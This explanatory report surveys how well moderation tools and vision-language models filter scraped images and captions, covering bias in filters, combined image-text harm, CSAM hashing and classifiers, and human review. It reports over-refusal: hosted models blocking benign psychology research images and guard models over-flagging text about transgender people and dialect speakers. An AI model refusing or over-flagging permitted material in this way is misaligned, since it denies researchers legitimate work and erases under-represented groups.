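Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, tested three moderation tools on 1,500 AI-generated images. The tools were Google's guard model ShieldGemma, Amazon's image classifier Rekognition, and OpenAI's moderation service. The researchers made 250 images from ordinary news captions and 250 for each of five kinds of harm, using prompts written to produce that harm. Eight people labelled the images, with at least four votes on each, and even a mild case counted as harmful.

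Each cell gives precision, then recall, in percent:

| Harm | ShieldGemma | OpenAI | Rekognition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 10.0 / 20.1 | 98.2 / 30.4 | 64.7 / 70.7 |
| Violence | 59.3 / 37.2 | 93.4 / 68.6 | 93.7 / 63.4 |
| Self-harm | 9.4 / 58.5 | 93.3 / 14.9 | 17.5 / 64.9 |
| Hate speech | 22.4 / 56.0 | 3.5 / 4.3 | 100.0 / 6.8 |
| Stereotypes | 9.9 / 31.7 | 5.2 / 8.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

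When OpenAI's service flagged an image as sexual or violent, it was nearly always right, but it missed 70 percent of the sexual images and 31 percent of the violent ones. Rekognition did about as well on violence. It found more of the sexual images, but a third of its flags for sexual content were wrong. ShieldGemma's flags for sexual content were right only 10 percent of the time, which is no better than picking images at random, since about 12 percent of the images were sexual.

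All three tools flagged an image when its score passed 0.5, and some of the low recall comes from that threshold. AUC measures how well the scores separate harmful images from harmless ones without a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful image scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column below gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much the annotators agreed with each other.

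| Harm | ShieldGemma AUC | OpenAI AUC | Rekognition AUC | Annotator agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Violence | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Self-harm | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Hate speech | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Stereotypes | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

OpenAI's service found only 15 percent of the self-harm images, yet its AUC for them was 0.95. It usually scored these images higher than other images, but most of their scores were below the 0.5 threshold. A dataset team could find many more by lowering the threshold. Changing the threshold would not help with stereotypes, because all three tools gave harmful and harmless images about the same scores.

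This failure is partly because neither ShieldGemma nor OpenAI's service has a category for hate speech or stereotypes. The researchers used the highest score from any category instead. A VLM given a written definition of bias might do better, but they didn't test one. The tools may also do better on scraped photographs, since their developers probably trained them mainly on real images.

Some of the misses are disputable. For example, annotators disagreed about a picture of a rally with British flags, which some took as a sign of hostility to outsiders. All eight annotators were Greek, and people from elsewhere might recognise different stereotypes.

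### Bias that no single picture contains

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 photographs captioned "nurse", and 9,500 of them show women. Each photograph of a woman at work is harmless, so a filter that judges one item at a time should pass it. But a model trained on the collection may learn the stereotype that nurses are women from the proportions, even though the filter made no mistakes.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, looked for patterns in how a whole web dataset depicts different groups of people. Their software drew more than 276 million boxes around people and labelled each person's perceived gender and race or ethnicity. Men, and people the software perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, appeared disproportionately often with crime-related and negative content. A filter that judges each image separately would leave this pattern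 in place, because a single news photograph of an arrest breaks no sensible rule.

The researchers also compared the dataset with CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion, which were trained on such data. A simple linear formula based on how often each gender appeared alongside a concept predicted 60 to 70 percent of the gender bias in these models. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a team could delete every sexist meme from its data and still train a biased model.

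To find this kind of bias, a team has to count, for example by having a VLM record the apparent gender and occupation of the person in each photograph and a program add up the results. But the VLM's own bias can affect the counts. *Ask Me Again Differently* (Malik, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) measured bias in five VLMs by asking them questions about images of people who differed in gender, race, age and skin tone. The least biased model scored 98, where 0 would mean no bias. The paper also found that one wording of a question isn't enough to measure bias reliably. The team should therefore check the counts against a sample that people have labelled.

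Removing unsafe items won't correct a skew in the dataset. A team has to change the proportions, for example by adding photographs of male nurses if most of the nurses pictured are women.

### Harm that depends on image and text together

In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs catch harm that arises only when an image and a text are combined. They used 8,187 pairs of a real photograph and a short text. Annotators rated the image alone, the text alone and the pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" meant that the material dealt with a harmful subject without promoting it, as a history lesson might. In one pair, a photograph of a rooftop and the words "I've always wondered what falling feels like" are each innocent alone but together suggest suicide.

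The models classified about 90 percent of the pairs correctly when the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe. Accuracy fell to between 20 and 55 percent, depending on the model, when the image and the text were each safe and only the combination was unsafe. Random guessing among the three labels would be right 33 percent of the time.

In 34 percent of the errors on images and text judged together, the model had classified each correctly when given them separately, so the failure was in combining them. Recognising the harm in the remark "They all look the same" under a photograph of Korean schoolchildren also requires combining the image and the text.

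The researchers also tried instructing the models to assess the image, then the text, then the two together. This raised F1 from 0.46 to 0.54 for GPT-4o and from 0.42 to 0.51 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. The stronger models' scores changed by a point or less. No model in this test scored above 0.65, while human annotators reached 0.91. The instruction is worth trying with a small model but is unlikely to solve the problem.

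The newest models in the study date from 2025. A language model wrote the texts as questions and remarks to a chatbot, which differ from scraped captions, so recall on memes could be higher or lower. The results are still a good reason for a team to include pairs like these in its own test set.

*Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (Xing, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of 2,455 memes from real posts on X, the Chinese platform Weibo and 4chan's loosely moderated politics board. Each meme comes with the text of its post. The researchers classed 1,318 of the memes as hateful. Of these, 1,062 came from 4chan, 132 from X and 124 from Weibo, as inferred from the published recall figures.

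The table shows the share of hateful memes that three models found when they received both the meme and the post:

| Model | 4chan | X | Weibo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 71% | 26% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 | 71% | 11% | 17% |

Gemini 3 found 755 of the 1,062 hateful memes from 4chan but only 14 of the 132 from X. Of the memes it flagged on X, 88 percent were hateful, so someone who read only those would have little reason to suspect that it had missed most of the hateful ones.

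Hateful posts on 4chan often contain slurs and open abuse, which are easy to recognise. On X, hate more often appears within arguments about politics and war, and on Weibo it often concerns nations and current events. Because 4chan is mainly English and Weibo mainly Chinese, the benchmark can't separate the effect of language from that of subtlety. Either way, a filter that works on one source may fail on another, so a team that scrapes several should measure recall on each.

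Adding the post text had mixed effects. Gemini 3's recall rose from 42 to 60 percent, while its precision fell from 93 to 86 percent. GPT-4o's recall rose from 80 to 89 percent, and its precision fell from 94 to 84 percent. A team that reviews its flags would probably accept the lower precision in return for higher recall. But some smaller models found fewer hateful memes when given the post text, and Qwen3-VL's recall on Weibo fell from 77 to 67 percent. The team with the humour dataset should therefore test its model with and without captions.

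The reference labels may favour some of these models. Three VLMs proposed labels, people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed, and three graduates then voted on the results. Xing and colleagues also tested one of those VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and it had the highest F1. Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.1V come from the same families as two of the labelling models, so they may label memes similarly. The researchers discarded memes that remained ambiguous after review, so recall on an ordinary scrape could be lower.

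Some people disguise harmful content. In *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that human viewers recognised most of it, but VLMs often missed it.

### Whose material the DataComp filter removed

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed audit of wrongful removals, examines an older filter used on DataComp, a public collection of captioned web images. DataComp's builders used CLIP to score how well each image matched its caption and kept the best-matching 30 percent. This filter selects for matching, not safety, so the losses aren't mistaken safety verdicts, but they show how an automated step can unintentionally change who appears in a dataset.

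Hong and colleagues repeated the filtering on 12.8 million pairs and compared what it kept for different groups:

- *Gender.* In a sample of images with one face, Amazon's software classified 42 percent more faces as male than as female before filtering. Afterwards, the gap was 64 percent.
- *Age.* Images of girls survived more often than images of boys, but above the age of 20 the pattern reversed. Older women lost particularly heavily.
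- *Race.* The filter kept the smallest share of images classified as Asian, followed by White, Latino and Black. It kept 35 percent of the images of Black men and 29 percent of those of Black women.
- *Sexuality and gender identity.* Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" were much less likely to survive than captions with other identity words.
- *Language.* The filter kept 48 percent of English captions. The other figures imply that it kept only about 20 percent of captions in other languages, which raised the English share from 36 percent to about 57 percent.

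The language gap is unsurprising, because CLIP learned mainly from English captions. The other gaps are harder to explain, but they may arise partly because some groups appear more often on websites with more careful image descriptions. The audit used software to guess gender, age and race from faces, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

The image and text results don't always agree. The filter kept images of women less often than images of men, yet it kept 61 percent of captions containing "woman" or "women", twice the average. A team that checks only captions or only faces could draw the wrong conclusion about who is missing.

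Before applying the CLIP filter, DataComp's builders ran a separate NSFW filter, which missed a lot of sexually explicit text. Among 400,000 pairs, Hong and colleagues found 211 sexually explicit texts from websites that a commercial service had classed as NSFW. At that rate, the full collection of 12.8 billion pairs would contain between 6.3 and 7.2 million such texts. The CLIP filter removed all but 11 of the 211, although it wasn't designed to catch them. The combined pipeline also removed harmless captions about gay and transgender people.

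### Newer evidence on gender, dialect and language

Few such measurements exist for VLM filters, particularly of error rates by the gender, skin tone or sexuality of the people pictured. Malik and colleagues show that VLMs answer questions about people in biased ways, but they don't test whether VLMs wrongly flag some people's photographs more often. Most of the evidence so far comes from text.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three guard models and four older text filters on sentences from web pages and compared how often each flagged sentences about transgender and cisgender people. One of the older filters was the blocklist behind C4, the web corpus described in the first section. The table shows results for the blocklist and the guard models, but not for the other three older filters, which are two trained classifiers and a list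 of racial and misogynist slurs.

| Filter | Cisgender | Transgender |
|---|---:|---:|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

All four guard models flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often. The percentages are high because the comparison included only sentences that at least one older filter had already flagged. The guard models flagged only 1.5 to 4.2 percent of the sentences that none of the older filters had flagged.

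The slur list showed the opposite pattern. It flagged 3.5 percent of the transgender mentions and 5.7 percent of the cisgender ones, because it contains no slurs aimed at transgender people. A low flagging rate for a group can therefore mean that the filter misses abuse against that group.

Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 91 percent of what the guard models flagged. One sentence they would have kept describes a drag queen in a story as a stand-in for the activist Sylvia Rivera. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so 91 percent isn't the false-alarm rate on ordinary text. The result still suggests that a team should read some flagged posts about transgender people before deleting them all.

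For images, the evidence on LGBTQ content is mostly testimony. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants examined a hypothetical filter for sexually explicit pictures. They expected it to remove images of drag performers and transgender people regardless of context, and worried about young people who depend on online communities. Their concern fits the results for text, but four people's expectations can't show how often such removals happen. Reclaimed slurs are also difficult to filter because members of the same community may disagree about them. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) concludes that automated moderation doesn't capture those differences.

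Dialect can change a filter's verdict even when the meaning stays the same. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used a language model to rewrite 4,616 image-generator prompts in each of five English dialects. One harmless prompt described a photograph of an unmade bed. NSFW-T, a small text classifier, gave the original a toxicity score of 0.07 and the African American English version 0.69.

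NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6 percent of all the harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4 percent in African American English and 43.8 percent in Chicano English. Its false-alarm rate was about the same for Indian English as for standard American English, and lower for Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service missed most of the harmful prompts, flagging 30 percent in standard American English, about 27 percent in African American English and 25 percent in Jamaican English.

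Kim and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar spelling alone explained the results by adding random typing errors to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did. The typing errors didn't produce the same effect, so the filters were responding to features of the dialects. Retraining NSFW-T on equal amounts of each dialect removed most of the gap.

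These rates come from machine-written prompts and text filters, so they won't carry over directly to a VLM applied to real captions, but the method would. A team could rewrite a few hundred safe captions in the dialects found in its posts, keep the images the same, and compare how often the filter flags each version.

### Historical, medical, artistic and news images

Old pictures and captions often contain attitudes and words that a current policy forbids. In *Institutional Books — Visual Elements*, Mendez, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with 22.6 million pictures from Harvard Library's scanned books. A language model captioned 18.5 million of them, and the team tried existing safety models on the captions to find harmful patterns.

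The team soon decided that the work needed a research project of its own and released the captions "as is". They suspect that what counts as appropriate depends heavily on context, and that historical collections need their own tools. Their experience is a reason for caution, but they report no error rates.

Their captions also show why screening a description can fail. One picture showed only a finger that had strayed into the scan, but the model used text from the surrounding page and described someone demonstrating a Japanese abacus. A safety model that read this caption would have judged a scene that wasn't in the picture.

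Error rates for medical, artistic and news images are also hard to find, but *VLSU* offers some indirect evidence. In its tests, models often mislabeled safe or borderline image-text pairs, including educational material about historical events, when the image or the text was unsafe on its own. A filter could easily make the same mistake with a museum's battlefield photograph and its factual caption.

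The posts from verified news and science organisations in the previous section are a poor guide to how the filter handles legitimate graphic images, because most of them probably show nothing graphic. A collection of war photography or surgical images is a much harder test.

### The dispute over strict filtering

The argument for a strict filter is that a published dataset can spread harmful material indefinitely, while a project with images to spare, such as *MONET*, can lose some harmless ones to false alarms. Friedrich and colleagues trained image generators on filtered and unfiltered collections and found that safety filtering caused no systematic loss of image quality.

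The safety benefit may not last, however. Further training on only safe images raised the rate of unsafe output for every version, so filtering the original collection doesn't guarantee that a model will stay safe.

Critics of strict filtering worry that image quality scores don't measure how well the training data represents different groups. A generator trained on very few pictures of drag performers could still produce sharp, attractive images. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that filters reduced harmful text but made groups vulnerable to discrimination even more under-represented. Those groups are also frequent targets of abuse, and a filter that can't distinguish an insult from a victim's account of it will remove both.

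Loose filtering can harm the same people, because it leaves more abuse of them in the dataset. The choice of how strictly to filter therefore depends more on the size of each loss than on principle. In an invented example, 100,000 harmless posts mention transgender people, and a filter wrongly flags them 1.7 times as often as other safe posts. If it flags 1.5 percent of other safe posts, the team loses 2,550 of the 100,000, but if it flags 15 percent, the team loses 25,500. A strict filter can thus turn the same relative bias into a serious loss of coverage.

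A more lenient instruction reduces that loss but lets more unsafe material through. In a related test in *VLSU*, changing the instructions to Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, cut its refusals of borderline requests from 62 to 10 percent, but also cut its refusals of clearly unsafe requests from 91 to 54 percent. Refusing a chatbot user's request is a different task from filtering a dataset, but a team that softens its prompt should expect a similar tradeoff and measure it.

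How strict the filter should be also depends on the type of harm. OpenAI's scores separated sexual and violent images well from harmless ones, so lowering the threshold should catch many more unsafe images for each harmless one it removes. The scores were close to random for stereotypes, so a lower threshold would remove harmless and harmful images at about the same rate. A team can therefore justify strict automatic removal more easily for pornography and gore than for bias and offensive language. It would do better to keep posts flagged for bias or offensive language until someone has looked at them, and to compare false alarms across groups before deleting anything.

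## What if the model refuses, or the material is illegal to hold?

A hosted VLM runs on its provider's servers, and the team may get no verdict on an image. The provider's safety filter may block the request before the model processes the image, or the model may reply that it can't help with such content. Providers aim these blocks mainly at sexual and violent content, so the unlabeled posts are likely to include some of the worst in the collection.

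### What GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked

Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Affect Analysis*, ran into such blocks while studying emotion. They tested how well 16 VLMs could predict the feelings that a picture evokes in an average person, using three collections that psychologists had built for experiments. Two hosted models, which they tested in October 2025, refused to process some of the pictures:

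| Collection | Images | Blocked by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Blocked by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| International Affective Picture System (IAPS) | 692 | 58 (8.4%) | 34 (4.9%) |
| Nencki Affective Picture System | 504 | 15 (3.0%) | 0 |
| Library of AI-Generated Affective Images | 480 | 15 (3.1%) | 0 |
| Total | 1,676 | 88 (5.3%) | 34 (2.0%) |

Gemini blocked images in every collection, while GPT-4.1 blocked only images from IAPS, some of which contain nudity. Gemini blocked at least 54 images that GPT-4.1 accepted. The prompts asked about emotions and contained no safety policy, so the difference comes from the providers' own rules. The images have emotion ratings but no safety labels, so the counts don't show how many blocks a dataset team would have agreed with.

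Leaving out blocked images can also make a model look better than it is. Gemini 3 Flash processed all 692 IAPS images and had an F1 score of 68.5 percent for naming the main emotion. It scored 71.8 percent on the 634 images that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash had accepted. The blocked images were therefore harder than the rest, and a team that scored its filter only on the images that received an answer would probably get an inflated score too.

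Nowicki and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash in March 2026, and none of the models blocked any images, including the nudes in IAPS. The researchers call this kind of filtering "opaque and unstable over time".

### Counting a refusal as a flag

*From Perception to Punchline* (December 2025) used this behaviour in building its meme dataset, treating every refusal or safety warning from a commercial VLM as a flag. The rule is easy to set up because it needs no written policy or labelled examples, and it should catch a good deal of nudity and gore.

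A provider's filter is less likely to catch a hateful joke in mild words. Sentiment analysis rated 69.8 percent of the captions in this dataset as neutral, which *From Perception to Punchline* attributes to deadpan humour that works only with the picture. A racist meme can use the same deadpan style, and may contain no explicit image or abusive word for the filter to detect.

The dataset contains more than 4,000 memes, of which 3,713 went into training and testing. The paper attributes the final numbers to filtering and preprocessing together, so the difference isn't a count of refusals.

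A refusal can also have many causes. The provider may forbid content that the team allows, such as a photograph of surgery. If the instructions require identifying a person in the picture, the model may decline for privacy reasons, which have little to do with whether the post is offensive. An overloaded server or a damaged file can also leave a post without a verdict, and a carelessly written program will record that as a refusal too. In a collection where 97 percent of posts are safe, random technical errors will almost all affect harmless ones.

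The larger problem is that the provider can change what the model refuses without telling the team. A team that used refusals to screen the 1,676 emotional images would have removed 88 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 34 with GPT-4.1, and none with either company's newer models. A team scraping four million posts could therefore apply one standard to the first two million and another to the rest. The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model refuses, as the test of Gemini 1.5 in the previous section showed.

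A refusal is some evidence that a post is unsafe, so a team shouldn't ignore it. But it comes with no category, reason or score, so a team that removes every refused post has nothing to adjust if this removes too much.

### Recording "no answer" separately

A better approach is to give the filter a third outcome besides "flag" and "pass". The program stores "no answer" with its apparent cause and keeps the post out of the dataset until something else has judged it:

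| What comes back | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Error message or time-out | Busy server or damaged file | Try again, then check the file |
| Notice that the provider blocked the request | Provider's safety filter | Hold the post and use a local model |
| Written refusal | The model's training | Hold the post and use a local model |
| Reply with no valid verdict | The model ignored the output format | Try again, then use another model |

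The separate code also prevents misleading error rates. Suppose a labelled sample contains 300 unsafe posts, of which the model flags 240, passes 30 and doesn't answer for 30. If the program treats unanswered posts as passed, recall is 80 percent. If it treats them as flagged, recall is 90 percent. Dropping them gives 240 of 270, or 89 percent, which is high only because it excludes a tenth of the unsafe posts. A dataset paper should report the number of unanswered posts and what happened to them.

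A team can avoid the provider's filter by running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines. Nowicki and colleagues ran 11 such models locally and reported blocked images only for hosted models. Open models are not necessarily much worse, either. On the Nencki pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an F1 score of 80.4 percent and GPT-4.1 had 79.4, a difference small enough to be chance. Those scores are for naming emotions, which is a different task from applying a safety policy, but Gemma 4 also came fairly close to the commercial models on Bluesky posts.

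A local copy of the model stays the same until the team replaces it, so another researcher can repeat the screening a year later. The model can still refuse some requests, because its developers may have trained it to. Small models can also fail to follow the output format. In preliminary tests, Nowicki and colleagues found that models with fewer than 9 billion parameters failed to follow instructions more often when the sampling was more random, so a team should keep the temperature, which controls this randomness, at or near zero.

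Posts that no model will classify have to go to a person. That is reasonable for gore or adult pornography if the reviewer has agreed to see it, but it is the wrong step for an image that may show child sexual abuse.

### Why CSAM needs its own procedure

For the other harms in this report, a team can write a policy, run a prompt and have a reviewer check the flags, but doing the same with CSAM could break the law. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), possessing or creating CSAM is illegal in the United States, and developers may not use it even to test the safety of an AI model. For example, a research assistant who saves a flagged image to a shared folder for a second opinion makes another copy of it.

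US federal law also requires online service providers to report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the nonprofit that runs the national reporting hub. A university group that scrapes posts may not count as a provider, and other countries have different rules, so a team needs legal advice before it starts collecting. It also needs a written plan. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends registering with NCMEC or a local hotline and deciding in advance who reviews reports, how to escalate urgent cases, and who makes the decisions.

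Very few people should look at the images. At OpenAI, people review possible abuse only after a classifier has flagged it, and only trained experts on the responsible teams have access. The restriction protects both staff and the children in the images. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that each viewing victimises the children again.

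The team also can't use a hosted VLM to screen for CSAM. OpenAI bans any user who uploads CSAM and reports them to NCMEC. A program that sends every scraped image to OpenAI's models could upload CSAM before anyone on the team knew it was there. The team therefore has to check for CSAM before any image reaches the VLM or a human reviewer. OpenAI's general moderation service can't do this check because its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text.

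A team also can't measure a filter's recall in the usual way, because it would need a few hundred confirmed examples, which it can't legally hold. It has to rely on error rates from organisations with legal access to the material, and until November 2026 developers of CSAM classifiers had published very little.

### Matching images against known hashes

The established method compares a hash of each new image, which is a short digital fingerprint, with the hashes of images that experts have already confirmed as CSAM. The team therefore never needs the original abuse images.

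A perceptual hash is designed to stay nearly the same when somebody resizes or compresses a picture, whereas an ordinary file hash changes completely if one pixel is altered. A simple version shrinks the image to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares and writes a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for each darker one, which gives a string of 64 digits. A resized copy might differ from the original in two or three digits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. The program reports a match when the number of differing digits is below a chosen limit. A higher limit catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches. Systems in real use are more elaborate, but they also compare hashes for closeness.

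A team needs both matching software and a list of hashes, and OpenAI warns developers that not every service supplies both. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, is the dominant tool for matching known material, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*. NCMEC keeps lists of hashes, including one for AI-generated CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, offers a matching service for small businesses and startups. These services are mainly intended for companies, so an academic team should ask early whether it qualifies.

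Hash matching makes few false alarms, but it can't find an image that nobody has reported and confirmed. In *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), ROOST, a nonprofit that builds open-source safety tools, names sextortion and generative AI among the sources of new material. New images may also show a child who is still being abused, so hash matching misses some of the most urgent cases.

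### What researchers found in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, the web collection from the first section, shows the risk of relying on a general tool such as CLIP to remove illegal images. LAION distributed links and captions, and users downloaded the images themselves.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He started with images that LAION's own detector had scored as very likely unsafe and checked them against PhotoDNA without viewing them. He then searched for images similar to the matches and used a classifier to find more candidates. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Both figures are minimums because many links no longer worked and the search concentrated on images with high scores.

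LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed. LAION found them by comparing its links and image hashes with lists from the IWF, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Stanford, so its staff didn't have to look at the images. Anyone with an older copy can compare it with the new release and delete any entries the new release no longer includes, as MONET did.

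Re-LAION-5B is clean only of material that was on those lists. Even with known images removed, an image generator might still learn to produce CSAM from what remains, for example by combining adult pornography with ordinary pictures of children.

### OpenAI's classifier for new images

A classifier can estimate whether an image is CSAM even if the image is not on any hash list. Tech Policy Press counts fewer than five commercial products of this kind. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released another, along with what ROOST calls the first model card for any CSAM classifier. A model card describes how a model was built and how well it works.

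OpenAI developed the classifier with help from NCMEC, which made it possible to train and test on access-controlled data from past cases. The classifier gives a main signal for CSAM and a separate one for whether the image may be AI-generated. Vetted organisations can use it for free through OpenAI's online service. To be approved, they must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. Coop, a free review tool from ROOST, supports both steps, but a research group would still need trained people to use it.

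According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48 percent fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. In a hypothetical case where the existing tool flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them correctly, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. Reviewers would open 480 fewer images, and precision would rise from 10 to about 19 percent, which fits OpenAI's statement that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. The comparison leaves out abusive images that both tools missed.

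Newsroom America also reports results from three companies that tested the classifier early. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases of drawings or animations that sexualised children.

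The result from fal is close to a measure of precision, but only for the flags with the highest confidence. The one-in-four figure is only a rough guide to precision, because a ban depends on a company's rules as well as on the image. SafetyKit measured recall, but for drawings and animations, which are a small part of what a scraper collects. None of the three figures gives the recall for photographs on the open web.

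The classifier also works much worse for some children. Rodriguez and colleagues report, from the model card, that its main signal caught about 61.3 percent of the CSAM images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. The miss rate for images of Black children was therefore two and a half to four times as high. ROOST adds that results were weaker for the youngest children and that OpenAI had not tested video.

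Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and expect it to investigate the causes and show improvement. They note that the test images may not reflect real cases and that US racial categories are a poor measure of how people look. No other developer publishes such figures, so nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better. One of the five writers, Camille François, works at ROOST, which connected its own tool to the classifier at launch, so the group is closer to the release than most outside critics would be. Both ROOST and OpenAI want independent tests of all such classifiers, and ROOST has begun a study of their accuracy.

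Precision on a web scrape could be far lower than in any of these results. ROOST notes the model card's warning that precision on real traffic can be very different from precision on a test set, and CSAM is an extreme case because it is so rare. Thiel's 3,226 suspected entries are about one in 1.8 million of LAION-5B's images. At that rate, the humour team's four million posts would contain about two such images. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless image in 10,000 would add about 400 false alarms, and someone with the training and authority to look would have to open them all. The true rate is probably higher than Thiel's minimum, and it varies greatly between sources. A team without a trained and authorised reviewer shouldn't collect images from a source where it expects to find CSAM.

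## How is the work divided between the model and human reviewers?

After handling CSAM separately, a team still has to decide which of the remaining posts people will review. The humour team can't review all four million, so people won't check most of the filter's classifications. The team's choice of posts to review affects whether the remaining errors are mostly unsafe posts left in the dataset or harmless posts removed from it.

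### Four ways to divide the posts

*People review only flagged posts.* Reviewers can restore posts that the model flagged by mistake, but they never see the unsafe posts it missed. On Bluesky, that would be the third of unsafe posts that Gemini 3.5 missed. Meta used a version of this arrangement in 2025. According to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, language models took posts out of the review queue when the company was sure they broke no rule. Users of a platform can still report a post that the model wrongly cleared, but a dataset has no users to do this until its release.

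*People review only the posts that the model passes.* The model deletes everything it flags, and reviewers check the rest for harmful posts it missed. They see little harmful material, but nobody restores posts deleted by mistake. Since a filter passes most posts, reviewing all of those takes nearly as long as reviewing everything, so teams usually check a sample, as Qilin's experts did.

The program removes posts that score above a high threshold and passes those that score below a low one. People review only the posts in between, where the model is uncertain, so nobody checks the errors it makes with confidence.

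*Several models vote, and people settle disagreements.* People don't review unanimous verdicts, so they don't catch mistakes that all the models share. Suppose three models each miss 20 percent of the humour team's 120,000 unsafe posts. All three would miss 960 posts if their errors were independent, and 24,000 if they all missed the same ones. The real number would fall somewhere between, and adding models from the same family may not lower it much.

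The table compares the arrangements that need only one model, using the invented figures from the earlier threshold example and assuming that reviewers make no mistakes. The filter flags posts that score above 0.5. In the last row, the program removes posts above 0.8 and people review those between 0.5 and 0.8.

| People review | Posts reviewed | Unsafe posts they see | Unsafe posts left in | Harmless posts removed |
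|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged posts | 240,000 | 96,000 | 24,000 | 0 |
| Passed posts | 3,760,000 | 24,000 | 0 | 144,000 |
| The middle | 160,000 | 30,000 | 24,000 | 14,000 |

Reviewing only the posts with middle scores saves 80,000 reviews compared with checking every flag, but the team loses 14,000 harmless posts. The team has time for 300,000 reviews, so it could use the remaining 140,000 to check posts that score just below 0.5 and find some of the harmful ones the model missed.

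### Setting the thresholds from costs

A team can choose its thresholds by putting a price on each kind of error. Suppose the humour team decides that publishing an unsafe post costs it $5 and losing a harmless one costs $0.50. A review takes about 20 seconds and costs $0.10. If a post has probability *p* of being unsafe, the expected costs are:

- pass it: *p* × $5
- remove it: (1 − *p*) × $0.50
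- review it: $0.10

The cheapest choice depends on *p*:

| Probability that the post is unsafe | Pass | Remove | Review | Cheapest |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1% | $0.05 | $0.495 | $0.10 | Pass |
| 10% | $0.50 | $0.45 | $0.10 | Review |
| 50% | $2.50 | $0.25 | $0.10 | Review |
| 90% | $4.50 | $0.05 | $0.10 | Remove |

Passing a post costs the same as reviewing it when *p* is 0.10 / 5, or 2 percent. Removing a post costs the same as reviewing it when *p* is 1 − 0.10 / 0.50, or 80 percent. The team should therefore send posts with *p* between 2 and 80 percent to human reviewers. Without reviewers, it should remove every post with *p* above 0.50 / (5 + 0.50), or about 9 percent.

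If harmless posts are so plentiful that losing one costs only $0.05, removing a post is always cheaper than having a person review it. The team should then send no posts to reviewers and delete any with more than about a 1 percent chance of being unsafe. This is the reasoning behind *MONET*'s rule of removing whatever any detector flags.

These thresholds apply to true probabilities, which a model's raw scores may not match. How much weight to give a harmful item the filter misses is a judgement, and the weight should differ between a crude insult and a photograph of a corpse.

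Meta made a similar distinction in 2025, when it kept searching for severe violations but relied more on user reports for milder ones. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half, while the prevalence of violating content changed little in most problem areas. Meta was also allowing more speech at the time, so the figures don't show how much of this came from searching less.

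### Models and professional reviewers on the same videos

The usefulness of a review also depends on whether the reviewer is more accurate than the model. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from content that an advertiser considers unsuitable. All four researchers work for Zefr, a brand safety company.

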